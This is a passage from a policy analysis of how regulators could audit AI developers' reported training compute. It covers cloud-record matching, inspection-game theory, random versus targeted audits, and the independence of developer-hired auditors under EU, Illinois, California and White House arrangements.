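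The AI Office could send similar letters to developers. A tax authority can't threaten a whole country with a 50% chance of a thorough audit, but an authority overseeing 40 developers could plausibly audit 20. With so few developers, though, it would have trouble measuring whether the letters worked. If four were filing false figures and two stopped because of the letters, the authority would be unlikely to notice. Trials of inspections bear on which developers it should audit.

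### Matching a developer's figure against a cloud company's

The gap between the two kinds of income suggests that the AI Office should get part of each compute figure from someone other than the developer. If cloud companies reported large customers' chip-hours (chips multiplied by hours of use), the AI Office could compare them with every developer's filing and see when a developer had filed nothing. The comparison would cost little, so it could cover all cloud customers instead of a sample.

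A cloud company has its own reasons to record this use correctly. It charges the customer for the chips and counts the payment as revenue, so it would have to falsify its invoices and accounts to hide a training run. A developer would need to persuade the cloud company to take that risk.

Matching is best at exposing large lies. The earlier run on 10,000 H100 chips used 8.4 million chip-hours and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, at 40% utilisation. Even with the chip-hours on record, the developer could get below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP by claiming 33% utilisation, which is within the usual range. A run on 25,000 chips for the same time would use 21 million chip-hours and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would then have to claim about 13% utilisation, and the AI Office would want to know why such an expensive cluster had been used so inefficiently.

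Even a moderate improvement in detection could help where the law limits the fine. If matching raised the smaller developer's chance of punishment in the last section from 10% to 30%, the fine needed to deter that developer would fall to just below the EU's €15 million ceiling.

Developers would probably label training as research, which the cloud company's records may not expose. The split between training and research is like the Danes' self-reported income, so the authority would still have to audit it. A mismatch between a developer's report and the cloud company's records can also be innocent, for example when the developer rents chips for training and then uses them to serve customers, so the authority should ask for an explanation before imposing a fine.

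Developers could also rent chips in a country whose cloud companies don't report. For this reason, Heim and colleagues expect that oversight through cloud companies would need wide international adoption. The EU could reduce the problem by requiring any developer that sells a model there to supply a statement from its cloud company, wherever the chips are. But the AI Office would then depend on the developer to name every cloud company it had used.

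### Developers that own their data centres

Matching is much less effective for a developer that trains models on its own chips, because the cloud company and the customer are the same business. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that some leading AI companies ran their own data centres or had exclusive partnerships with companies that did. They argued that a developer should not be able to avoid the rules by labelling its computing as internal use.

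Extending the reporting duty to internal use would help a little. The data-centre team would have to report chip-hours separately from the team that calculates training compute, so a false figure would need more people's cooperation, and any of them might reveal it. But both teams answer to the same managers, who could agree on a number before either team reports.

Chip sellers are more independent, but they know less. A seller can report how many chips a developer bought and how fast they are, but not how long they ran, at what utilisation or for what purpose. At 40% utilisation, a company needs about 800 H100s to perform 10^25 operations in a year and about 8,000 to perform 10^26. The AI Office could therefore use sales records to rule out companies with far fewer chips, provided they hadn't rented or bought others elsewhere. It could also use them to identify which companies that filed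 no report were able to cross a threshold.

If a company has many chips, the authority can learn almost nothing about a particular model from sales records. A fleet of 25,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, enough for 30 training runs at the EU threshold, but the company might have used the chips for something else and done no such runs. The authority would have to examine the company's own logs.

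This weakness matters less in the EU, because developers with their own large data centres tend to have high revenue and therefore face a high maximum fine. Smaller developers, whose maximum fine may be too low, are more likely to rent their chips and so leave records with another company. American state law doesn't make up for the weakness in this way. If a large company trains its first model above 10^26 operations in its own data centre and doesn't report it, no independent cloud company has records that could expose the omission, and the state penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million.

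## Do random audits beat targeted ones?

An authority that can't audit every developer can pick some at random or target those whose figures look wrong. Targeting spends the audit budget where false reports seem most likely, but a developer that knows which figures look suspicious can avoid reporting them. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

### The inspection game

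Suppose a false compute report gains a developer €10 million. If the authority exposes it, the developer loses that gain and pays a fine of €40 million. An audit costs the authority €1 million and never misses a false report. The authority values exposing one at €4 million.

| | Authority audits | Authority doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer lies | Developer −€40 million, authority +€3 million | Developer +€10 million, authority 0 |
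| Developer is honest | Developer 0, authority −€1 million | Both 0 |

In every cell, one side would do better by switching. If developers lie, the authority wants to audit. If it audits, they want to be honest. Once they are honest, audits waste money, and once the audits stop, lying pays again. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and its only stable outcome is a mixture in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. For an audit rate q, the developer is indifferent when

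(1 − q) × 10 − q × 40 = 0, so q = 20%

The authority is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when 25% of reports are false, because 25% of €4 million equals the €1 million cost of an audit. At that rate, the authority audits 20 out of every 100 reports and exposes five false ones on average.

If legislators raise the fine to €90 million, the audit rate settles at 10 / (10 + 90) = 10%. The share of false reports stays at 25%, because it depends only on the authority's costs and rewards. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) derived this result for speeding drivers and the police. He argued that Becker, Stigler and others had treated the police as a risk that doesn't respond to what people do. A higher fine may reduce speeding at first, but the police then have less to do and patrol less, until speeding returns to its old level.

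Rewarding honesty fails in the same way in this game. If cheaper compliance reduces the gain from lying to €5 million, the audit rate falls to about 11% and the share of false reports stays at 25%. Cutting the cost of an audit from €1 million to €500,000 does help, lowering that share to 12.5%, because the authority is then willing to audit even when lies are rarer.

The paradox weakens if a larger fine gives the authority more to gain from exposing a lie. If it kept a tenth of each fine, raising the fine from €40 million to €90 million would raise its reward from €4 million to €9 million, and false reports would fall from 25% to 11%. Officials rarely keep the fines they impose, though a large fine may bring them prestige.

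If an audit exposes only half of the false reports it examines, the audit rate has to rise to 40% to keep the developer indifferent between lying and reporting honestly, and the share of reports that are false rises to half.

Complaints from honest companies also encourage lying. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which uses a version of the game to train one AI model to check another's answers, includes a cost for auditing an honest party. If each audit of an honest developer costs the authority €1 million in complaints on top of the cost of the audit, the share of false reports rises from 25% to 40%.

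Agarwal and colleagues also point out that players who adjust gradually may not settle at the stable mixture. Regulators and developers could instead repeat a cycle. After a scandal, regulators audit more and developers lie less. Auditors then find little, the government cuts the audit budget, and developers start lying again.

### How people play it

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. In each round, half of the players could steal from another player, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each of the others could spend 5 points to inspect one potential thief and received 10 points for catching a theft. The punishment was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for another 15. Half of the sessions began with the low punishment.

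Thieves kept the stolen points even when caught, so the predicted inspection rate was the gain from stealing divided by the punishment. That rate was 5/6 (83%) under the low punishment and 5/25 (20%) under the high one. The predicted theft rate was 50% under both.

Higher punishment reduced inspections, but by less than the theory predicted, because inspectors checked more often than predicted when punishment was high and less often when it was low. Higher punishment also reduced the odds that a given player would steal, by about 65% in Rauhut and Junker's statistical model, so a player with a 60% chance of stealing under the low punishment would have about a 34% chance under the high one. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not rational enough to play the game perfectly.

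*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the same pattern and adds that people learn only slowly in such situations. The study also had 196 participants and the same design, so it is probably the same experiment rather than independent confirmation.

For compute reports, the effect of a higher fine probably also falls between what Becker and Tsebelis predict. It should deter some lies, but part of that effect may be lost if the authority audits less. Lawyers and officials may reason more carefully than players in a laboratory, which would bring their behavior closer to Tsebelis's prediction. But they also get less practice, since a developer that trains one major model a year would need 15 years to face the choice as many times as the players did at each level of punishment.

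### Announcing the audit rate

The paradox arises because the authority decides each time whether an audit is worth its cost. If it can commit to a fixed audit rate, developers respond to that rate instead of guessing how often it will audit. In the example, developers lose on average by lying if the rate is above 20%.

| Fine | Audit rate if the authority decides afresh | False reports | Announced rate that deters all of them |
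|---|---|---|---|
| €40 million | 20% | 25% | Just above 20% |
| €90 million | 10% | 25% | Just above 10% |
| €190 million | 5% | 25% | Just above 5% |

With a €40 million fine and 100 reports, an authority that announces a 21% audit rate carries out 21 audits and receives no false reports, compared with 20 audits and 25 false reports if it announces nothing. One extra audit is enough because developers no longer expect the authority to stop checking when they report truthfully. A higher fine also becomes useful again, because it lets the authority deter everyone with fewer audits.

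Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, use the term "leadership" for this approach, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, reach a similar conclusion about AI companies' duty to remove a person's data from a trained model when asked. They prove that, in their model, the regulator gets better value from audits when it discloses their intensity than when it keeps it secret. In their simulations, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the company's by up to 75% compared with an existing approach. The first figure may be so large only because the auditor's starting payoff was very low, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

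Sticking to the announced audit rate is harder than announcing it. If the rate works, the authority spends €21 million on 21 audits and finds nothing, which looks like waste to anyone who doesn't understand that the audits deter false reports. A minister who cuts the programme saves the money immediately, while the false reports come later. A law requiring a minimum number of audits would make such cuts harder. The authority could also hold the random draw in public, so that developers can see it has kept to the announced rate.

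The promise also has to cover the whole year. In a talk abstract published by the research institute MS2Discovery, the mathematician Bernhard von Stengel describes how an inspector with a limited number of inspections can get people to obey the law by committing to a strategy, but only as long as inspections remain. If an authority has eight audits a year and has used them all by October, a developer that files in November can lie without risking an audit. The authority could instead give each report a separate 20% chance of being audited. For 40 reports, that means eight audits on average, but the authority should have enough staff for about 13 in case of an unlucky year.

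A fixed audit rate also ties up auditors whom the authority may need elsewhere. Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* compares an enforcer that commits in advance with one that waits to see how much non-compliance there is and adjusts its effort. Waiting is more attractive when enforcement can still undo the harm, for instance by making a developer carry out the safety evaluations it skipped. A sensible compromise for compute reports is to promise a minimum rate of random audits and remain free to exceed it, so that the authority can follow up a tip from an employee without cancelling the random audits.

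In the EU, random audits would probably have to start with requests for documents, since the Commission can evaluate a model for compliance only if the provider's answers are not enough. A provider selected at random might also object that the Commission had no particular reason to question it, so the Commission would be safer publishing its selection method beforehand.

### Checking only the suspicious figures

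An announced audit rate can vary from person to person. In 1985, the economists Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde studied a tax authority that audits everyone who declares an income below a cutoff and nobody else. People whose incomes are below the cutoff tell the truth because they know they will be audited. Those with higher incomes can avoid an audit by declaring exactly the cutoff amount, but they then pay tax on that amount. In the model, this rule does at least as well as auditing people at random.

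For compute, the suspicious reports are those just below a threshold. If an authority audited every report between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and none below, a cheating developer would escape the audit by reporting 4.9 × 10^24. Unlike the taxpayer, it would lose nothing by changing its figure, because its duties are the same anywhere below the threshold.

The rule still has some value because it forces the developer to tell a bigger lie. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to understate its compute by a factor of about 2.4 rather than 1.2. If outside estimates are typically off by a factor of two and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the chance of exposing the lie rises from 9% to 36%. The cutoff therefore works best if the authority also compares reports below it with outside estimates, or audits a random sample of them.

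Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png found in 1989 that when people are risk-averse, an authority that can commit to its audit rates should never audit any report with certainty, and should reward people whose reports turn out to be true. The first result also makes sense for the developer in the example. If a 21% chance of an audit deters it, auditing every report like its own costs nearly five times as much and deters no more lies.

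The audit rate should rise with the gain from lying. With a fine of €40 million, the authority needs an audit rate just above 9% to deter a developer that would gain €4 million, 20% for a gain of €10 million and 50% for a gain of €40 million. On this view, the authority should audit figures just below a threshold more often, even if most of them are true, because a developer above the threshold could have sent them.

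Rewards are less appealing in the example. If an honest developer received €5 million whenever the authority audited it, the required audit rate would fall only from 20% to about 18%, and the authority would pay out about €900,000 per honest report. Rewarding developers with an exemption from the next year's lottery would be cheaper, but they would then know when they could lie safely.

These theories don't give regulators a ready-made rule for auditing AI developers. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies for people who misreport strategically, but leaves open how to extend its guarantees to a finite number of people and to audits with noisy or partial results. AI regulators will face both problems, because they will have a few dozen developers to audit and their audits will be imperfect.

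### Checking past offenders more often

An authority can also use companies' past compliance to choose which ones to audit. In 1988, Winston Harrington studied a regulator that can't impose large fines and instead sorts companies into two groups. It rarely checks the first group. A company caught breaking the rules moves to the second, where it faces more checks, and can return to the first by passing a check.

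For example, suppose the law caps the fine for a false compute figure at €10 million, the same as the gain from lying. If every developer faces the same audit rate, that rate has to be 50% to deter lying. Now suppose the authority audits developers with a clean record at 10% and puts those it catches on a watch list, which they leave after a clean audit. With yearly reports and a 10% discount rate, auditing listed developers at about 27% is enough to keep them honest, because they earn more off the list and need a clean audit to leave it.

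Being off the list is more profitable because developers with clean records still lie. In this example, a developer spends about 27% of its time on the list, reporting honestly, and lies the rest of the time. The authority audits about 15% of reports on average. A uniform audit rate of 15% would never make any developer report honestly, so Harrington's rule gets more honest reporting from weak fines, but it falls far short of full compliance.

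A watch list, like the escalating fines discussed earlier, does little against a company that has never been caught, such as one that trains its first model above 10^25 FLOP and never files a report. It is more useful against a large company that has already been caught and trains a new model every few months.

### Developers that never file

In the EU, a developer that hides a model usually files nothing, so the authority has no figure to compare with a cutoff and no report to pick at random. It has to select from another list, such as companies that bought enough cloud computing or chips to cross the threshold.

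If ten of 200 such companies have each hidden a model and the authority audits 20 companies at random, it has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the hidden models. But each of the ten has only a 10% chance of being audited, half the chance needed to deter it in the example with a €40 million fine. To reach 20%, the authority would have to audit 40 companies, most of which have never trained a large model.

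Targeting can reduce that number. Suppose 40 of the companies sell models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and these companies have eight of the ten hidden models. If the authority directs 16 of its 20 audits at them, each faces a 40% chance of an audit. The other 160 companies face only a 2.5% chance, so the audits do little to deter a developer that can hide among them, for instance by using its model only for its own products and never publishing test scores.

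Neither random nor targeted audits reach companies that are missing from the list the authority chooses from. A developer that rents chips abroad through a subsidiary may be one of them, so improving the list may help more than improving how the authority chooses from it.

### When suspicion is a good guide

Targeted audits work to the extent that false reports look different from honest ones. Suppose 40 developers report their compute, four of them lie, and the authority can audit eight. The authority has outside estimates of each developer's compute, which are typically off by a factor of two, and ranks developers by how far the estimate exceeds the reported figure. The table shows each liar's approximate chance of being audited under three plans, assuming all four lie in the same way.

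| How the developer lies | Eight by lot | The eight most suspicious | The four most suspicious, then four by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports half its compute | 20% | 51% | 40% |
| Understates by a factor of 1.2 | 20% | 28% | 24% |
| Doctors its published details so that it looks safer than honest developers | 20% | 0% | 11% |

Targeting beats the lottery when developers can't influence the estimate, even if the estimate is rough. It fails completely against a developer that can, and no fine is large enough to make up for that. The mixed plan keeps most of targeting's gain in the first two rows and gives the third developer an 11% chance of an audit. At that chance, a €40 million fine is too small to deter a false report, but one slightly above €80 million is enough.

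The table understates one advantage of a pure lottery, which is that the authority doesn't need to know how developers lie. That is useful when nobody has yet caught a developer lying about compute. If the authority could run nine audits instead of eight, every developer would face a 22.5% chance of being audited, and a €40 million fine would deter all three kinds of lie.

### What inspections have achieved elsewhere

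Researchers have not tested audits of compute reports, but they have studied both kinds of inspection in other fields.

**Workplace safety in California.** David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in 2012 on inspections that the state's safety agency had assigned at random in dangerous industries. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and injury costs fell 26% more. The researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales. The study shows that random inspections can make workplaces safer, but it didn't compare them with inspections of workplaces the agency had chosen itself, so it doesn't show that random selection works better.

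The same three researchers studied that question in 2023, using a programme in which the federal safety agency, OSHA, had assigned some inspections at random among workplaces with many injuries. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented about twice as many by sending its inspectors there. OSHA would have needed good injury records to target inspections this way. A compute regulator has no past cases to learn from, so it can't expect to double its results in its first years.

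An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the strongest evidence for letting inspectors choose whom to inspect. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator and 960 industrial plants. They roughly doubled the number of inspections at half of the plants and required the regulator to assign the extra ones at random. Those plants complied only slightly more. The regulator mostly punished extreme polluters, and the random inspections found fewer of them than the inspections the regulator had chosen.

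When the regulator was free to choose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten inspections. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The estimate comes from a model of how the regulator and the plants behave, not from a direct comparison.

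How far this applies to compute reports depends on what inspectors know. A pollution inspector can see smoke, talk to neighbours and remember last year's visit. The AI Office can draw on published benchmark scores, some information about chips and very little experience of false compute figures. Its judgement about whom to audit may improve, but at first it probably deserves less trust than that of Gujarat's inspectors. Also, the polluters who did the most harm in Gujarat were the easiest to notice, whereas a developer that hides a dangerous model may take more care to look ordinary than one that is slightly above the threshold.

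**Air quality in the United States.** It is useful to announce the audit rate but not the dates. Under the Clean Air Act, many American monitors recorded air pollution only once every six days, on a published schedule. Eric Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare those days with the rest and found about 1.6% more particle pollution on the unmonitored days. The evidence suggested that people cut pollution for the monitored days, when local governments also issued more air-quality warnings. The difference was small on average but larger when a city risked breaking the pollution limit, which is when accurate measurement mattered most.

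If the authority inspected a developer's clusters on known dates, the developer could run undisclosed training between visits and leave only declared work for the inspector to see. The authority should publish the probability of an inspection but choose the dates at random, and it should ask for logs that cover the time between visits.

**Tax in Britain.** Audits can also change later reports. In a 2023 paper, Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw studied random audits of more than 53,000 British tax returns. Audited taxpayers declared more tax for the next five years, and the extra tax from those years made up 60% to 65% of the total revenue from the audits. Only those whose returns had contained errors changed their behaviour. The effect lasted longer for stable kinds of income, probably because the audit had shown the tax authority what to expect.

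Some parts of a compute figure are stable in the same way. Once an audit establishes how a developer counts the compute used for synthetic data, the developer can't easily go back to leaving it out. An audit reveals less about the length of next year's training run. People also responded to the threat of an audit in the Danish letters mentioned earlier, but the British result gives the authority a reason to carry out audits, not just threaten them.

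### Drawing training records by lot

With only a few dozen developers, an authority might be able to audit all of them every year, depending on its budget and who carries out the audits. At €1 million each, 40 audits would cost €40 million. Auditors still couldn't examine every hour of every training run, so they would have to choose between random and targeted checks of each company's records.

An auditor has to choose records from a list that includes the work a dishonest developer wants to hide. Xia and colleagues' system replays training steps that a provider claims to have performed, so it detects a provider that did less work than it claims, whereas a developer that understates its compute has done more. Every step on the developer's list may be genuine while a further week of training is missing, and Xia and colleagues say that passing their audit doesn't establish how much computing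 the provider used. An auditor of compute reports should therefore draw from a list of all chip use, such as a cloud company's bills.

Suppose the bills show 200 days on which a developer used a large cluster for what it calls exploratory research, and ten of those days were really part of a training run. An auditor who draws ten days at random has a 41% chance of picking at least one false day, so the developer's loss on detection must exceed 1.45 times its gain. If only one day is false, the chance is 5% and the loss must exceed 19 times the gain. These odds are the same as in the earlier example of replayed training steps. A €40 million fine for a €10 million gain is four times the gain, which is enough to deter the developer from misreporting ten days but not from misreporting one.

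A small false entry usually gains the developer little. In the earlier run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP over 35 days, relabelling one day would reduce the reported total by only 3%. But for a model at 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP trained at the same speed, relabelling one day would bring the reported total below the threshold. The auditor should therefore check more days when the total is close to a threshold.

These percentages hold only if the auditor recognises every false day it picks. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of exposing the ten false days falls from 41% to about 23%, and the loss has to be about 3.4 times the gain.

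Repeated audits of the same records help if the auditor draws a fresh sample each time. If ten of the 200 days are false, three audits of ten days each have about a 79% chance of picking at least one false day. The chance would stay at 41% if the auditor examined the same ten days every time.

An auditor can also sample suspicious records more heavily, and Xia and colleagues measured how much work this can save. Their auditor takes about 80% of its sample from the 15% of steps that look most unusual, and the rest from all remaining steps. They calculated how many of 100 steps the auditor would have to check for at least a 90% chance of picking an altered one, and timed the audits.

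| What the cheat altered | Steps to check, all by lot | Steps to check, mostly suspicious ones | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate in five steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate in ten steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

Targeting saved time when the altered steps looked unusual. None of the skipped updates looked unusual, so the auditor spent most of its effort checking the wrong steps. Xia and colleagues calculated the sample sizes knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't know. They also timed the audits on the records of a single small training run. The savings are therefore closer to a best case than to what an authority should expect.

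Xia and colleagues also have the provider seal its records before anyone draws the sample, so that it can't correct the chosen ones afterwards. An authority could do the same by having developers submit a digital fingerprint of their logs along with the compute figure. Logs altered later wouldn't match the fingerprint, but a developer could still write false logs in the first place.

Replaying a sample exactly also slows down training. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the settings and record-keeping that Xia and colleagues needed for exact replay lengthened the run by 13% to 50%. With the same slowdown, a 35-day frontier run would take about 5 to 17 days longer, and the delay could cost a developer more than complying with the duties. Comparing logs with bills and power records gives weaker evidence but doesn't require the developer to train differently.

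### Letting random audits improve the targeting

An authority that audits only suspicious developers doesn't learn how many of the others are lying. Suppose it audits eight out of 40 developers and finds that four of them lied. Its method seems to work well, but the other 32 could include no liars or ten. If it then audits developers that resemble the four, it will keep finding the same kind of lie and may never discover other kinds.

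Random audits can correct this. The injury predictions in the OSHA study depended on the agency having chosen some workplaces for inspection at random, which let the researchers compare them with similar workplaces that weren't inspected. A compute authority could use random audits in the same way to learn which warning signs actually accompany false figures.

With few developers, the authority would learn slowly. If it audits five of the 32 unsuspicious developers at random and finds them all honest, there could still be as many as 13 liars among the 32, at 95% confidence. If it audits five different ones in each of the next two years and again finds no liars, the upper limit falls to four, provided that developers haven't changed their behaviour. Records from inside the companies would give it far more data. Checking ten days at each of 40 developers gives 400 results in a year, although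 results from the same company are likely to resemble each other.

The authority has to set aside its random audits before it assigns the rest. In Xia and colleagues' sampler, an auditor that makes four checks or fewer directs all of them at suspicious steps, because the program rounds the targeted share up. An authority under pressure could easily do the same with its annual budget. If it has eight audits and starts with tips and odd-looking figures, it will probably find good reasons to use all eight on those cases. Drawing the random audits first, and announcing how many there will be, would stop urgent cases from using them up.

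## Can auditors hired by developers be trusted to catch false figures?

An authority without the staff to examine training records can require developers to hire outside auditors, as Illinois will from 2028. This costs the public little and allows annual checks of every known developer. But a developer that hides part of its compute also chooses and pays the auditor that is supposed to find the hidden compute.

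### What an auditor risks

An auditor that discovers a false compute figure faces a gamble much like the developer's. If it approves the figure, it keeps the client, and it loses only if somebody exposes it later. Honesty is at least as good a choice for the auditor when

chance of being caught × loss if caught ≥ profit lost by reporting the truth

Suppose an audit firm has ten clients, each worth €1.5 million in future profit. If it reports a client's false figure, it loses that client. If it approves the figure and is caught, it loses its licence and all ten clients, worth €15 million. The firm therefore loses less on average by reporting the false figure if the chance of being caught is above 1.5 / 15 = 10%.

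A firm with only three such clients must face a 33% chance of being caught to be deterred, because each client is a larger part of its business. Few companies train models above 10^26 operations, so a specialist auditor may well have only three clients. A large accountancy firm has much more to lose. A strict audit can also put off other developers with something to hide. If one honest report makes the ten-client firm lose three clients, the chance of being caught must be 30%.

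The developer can make approval even more attractive by offering the auditor a consulting contract worth more than the audit, which it can afford if a false figure gains it €10 million.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat show the risk of having companies hire their own auditors. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and sends the readings to the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit that cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

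Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years, alongside their separate trial of government inspections. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
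- Engineers from independent colleges measured 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took repeat measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range. False compute figures may cluster just below a threshold in the same way.

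Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so recruiting more honest firms doesn't fully explain the improvement.

These results suggest that auditors disclosed roughly a little over a third of violations under the old system, where about 44% of readings were really above the limit and auditors reported about 16% of readings as above it. Under the new system, they disclosed about 86% of violations. These estimates assume that auditors never reported a clean plant as dirty. They also may not hold for every plant, because the researchers chose some of the old-system plants to compare the same auditors in both groups.

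Suppose auditors of compute reports find 80% of false figures and the authority can prove half of the cases they disclose. If the auditors disclose 35% of what they find, the developer's chance of punishment is 80% × 35% × 50% = 14%, and deterring a false report that would gain the developer €10 million takes a fine of about €71 million. If they disclose 86%, the chance rises to 34% and a fine of about €29 million is enough. Actual compute auditors may disclose different shares, but the example shows how much an auditor's incentives could matter even if its technical skill stays the same.

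Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up their water. Capping the readings from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system reduces this estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues suggest that this reflects how the regulator punished violations, which left plants slightly above the limit with little to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

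The new system did not make more plants submit audits, and about 30% of plants in each group submitted none in a typical year. Similarly, honest auditors can't expose a developer that never hires one.

### Which part made auditors honest?

The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. The parts probably depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat measurements would let a dishonest auditor keep the extra money and invent the readings. Repeat measurements help less if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

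The evidence is weaker for two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonuses and the repeat checks. When the bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after allowing for earlier trends. Nobody had randomly varied the bonuses or compared auditors with and without them in the same period, so something else could have caused the rise. Auditors whose readings the engineers had recently checked also reported more accurately at old-system plants. An authority that copied only the bonuses, or only the repeat checks, couldn't count on the 80% reduction.

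### The new American audits

The three recent American arrangements leave the choice of auditor with the company.

| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who rechecks the work | What happens to a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new system | Drawn at random | Central pool | Independent engineers, 20% of readings | Lower pay in the second year; could lose its certificate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, presumably | No routine recheck in published summaries | The Act's penalties are aimed at developers |
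| California AB 1405 | Company | Company | State agency may investigate complaints | Can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general |
| White House accord | Company | Company, presumably | No recheck among its four layers | Company can replace it |

In Illinois, from 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to independently audit its compliance with the part of the Act on safety frameworks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The auditor's report must describe whether the developer complies. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that the Act has rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Publication helps because rivals and journalists can see an auditor's approval of a false claim. Latham & Watkins note that California and New York have no equivalent duty.

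California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an audit of internal controls needed to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work or having interests that would impair their independence, but it doesn't count a reasonable audit fee as such an interest. The law therefore still allows auditors to be paid by the companies they audit, the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

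An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer could therefore approve its controls and apply for a job there as soon as their part in the audit ends.

Other provisions make a bad audit easier to expose. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and describe any gaps in their access, and they may not retaliate against employees who report misconduct. But the state agency investigates after a complaint, and an auditor and a developer that both benefit from a false report have no reason to complain. Under the law, the audit report goes to the audited company, so outsiders may have little basis for a complaint.

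California's governor signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which Ramos describes as setting up a framework for independent audits of compliance with state law. The Paypers reports that a new centre at Binghamton University in New York will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review safety frameworks. Such an evaluator doesn't depend on a developer to rehire it, but the centre's announced work doesn't include checking training records.

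In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House AI accord, a one-page voluntary agreement (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company will have an outside auditor or evaluator assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). A committee of the company's own board will receive the results. The accord names no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and the companies will develop standards together (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing.

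None of the three expressly requires an auditor to check a compute figure. The accord covers controls in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. AB 1405 doesn't mention training compute, though someone could commission a covered audit that includes how a developer counts it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a frontier developer by the computing power used in training, so a company that hides its first model above the threshold also hides its duty to hire an auditor. A company that has declared one model will have an auditor, but that auditor needs to examine compute only if the company's safety framework depends on it, for example if the company commits to new tests after a fourfold increase in compute.

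### Why developers want to choose

Developers can reasonably want to choose their auditors, because few outsiders can read the logs of a frontier training run and tell research from training. Suppose an expert auditor finds 80% of false figures but discloses only 35% of those it finds, because it wants to keep the client. A novice assigned by the state finds 30% and discloses 86% of those. The expert then exposes 28% of all false figures and the novice 26%, so random assignment gains nothing if it replaces skilled auditors with unskilled ones. The authority can avoid this by assigning only firms that have passed a technical test, as long as there are several. If there is only one, repeat checks and paying auditors from a pool matter more than random assignment.

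A new auditor also needs time to learn how a developer keeps its records. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields such as finance, where learning a client's books is costly. A three-year term would spread that cost without letting the developer decide whether to renew the term.

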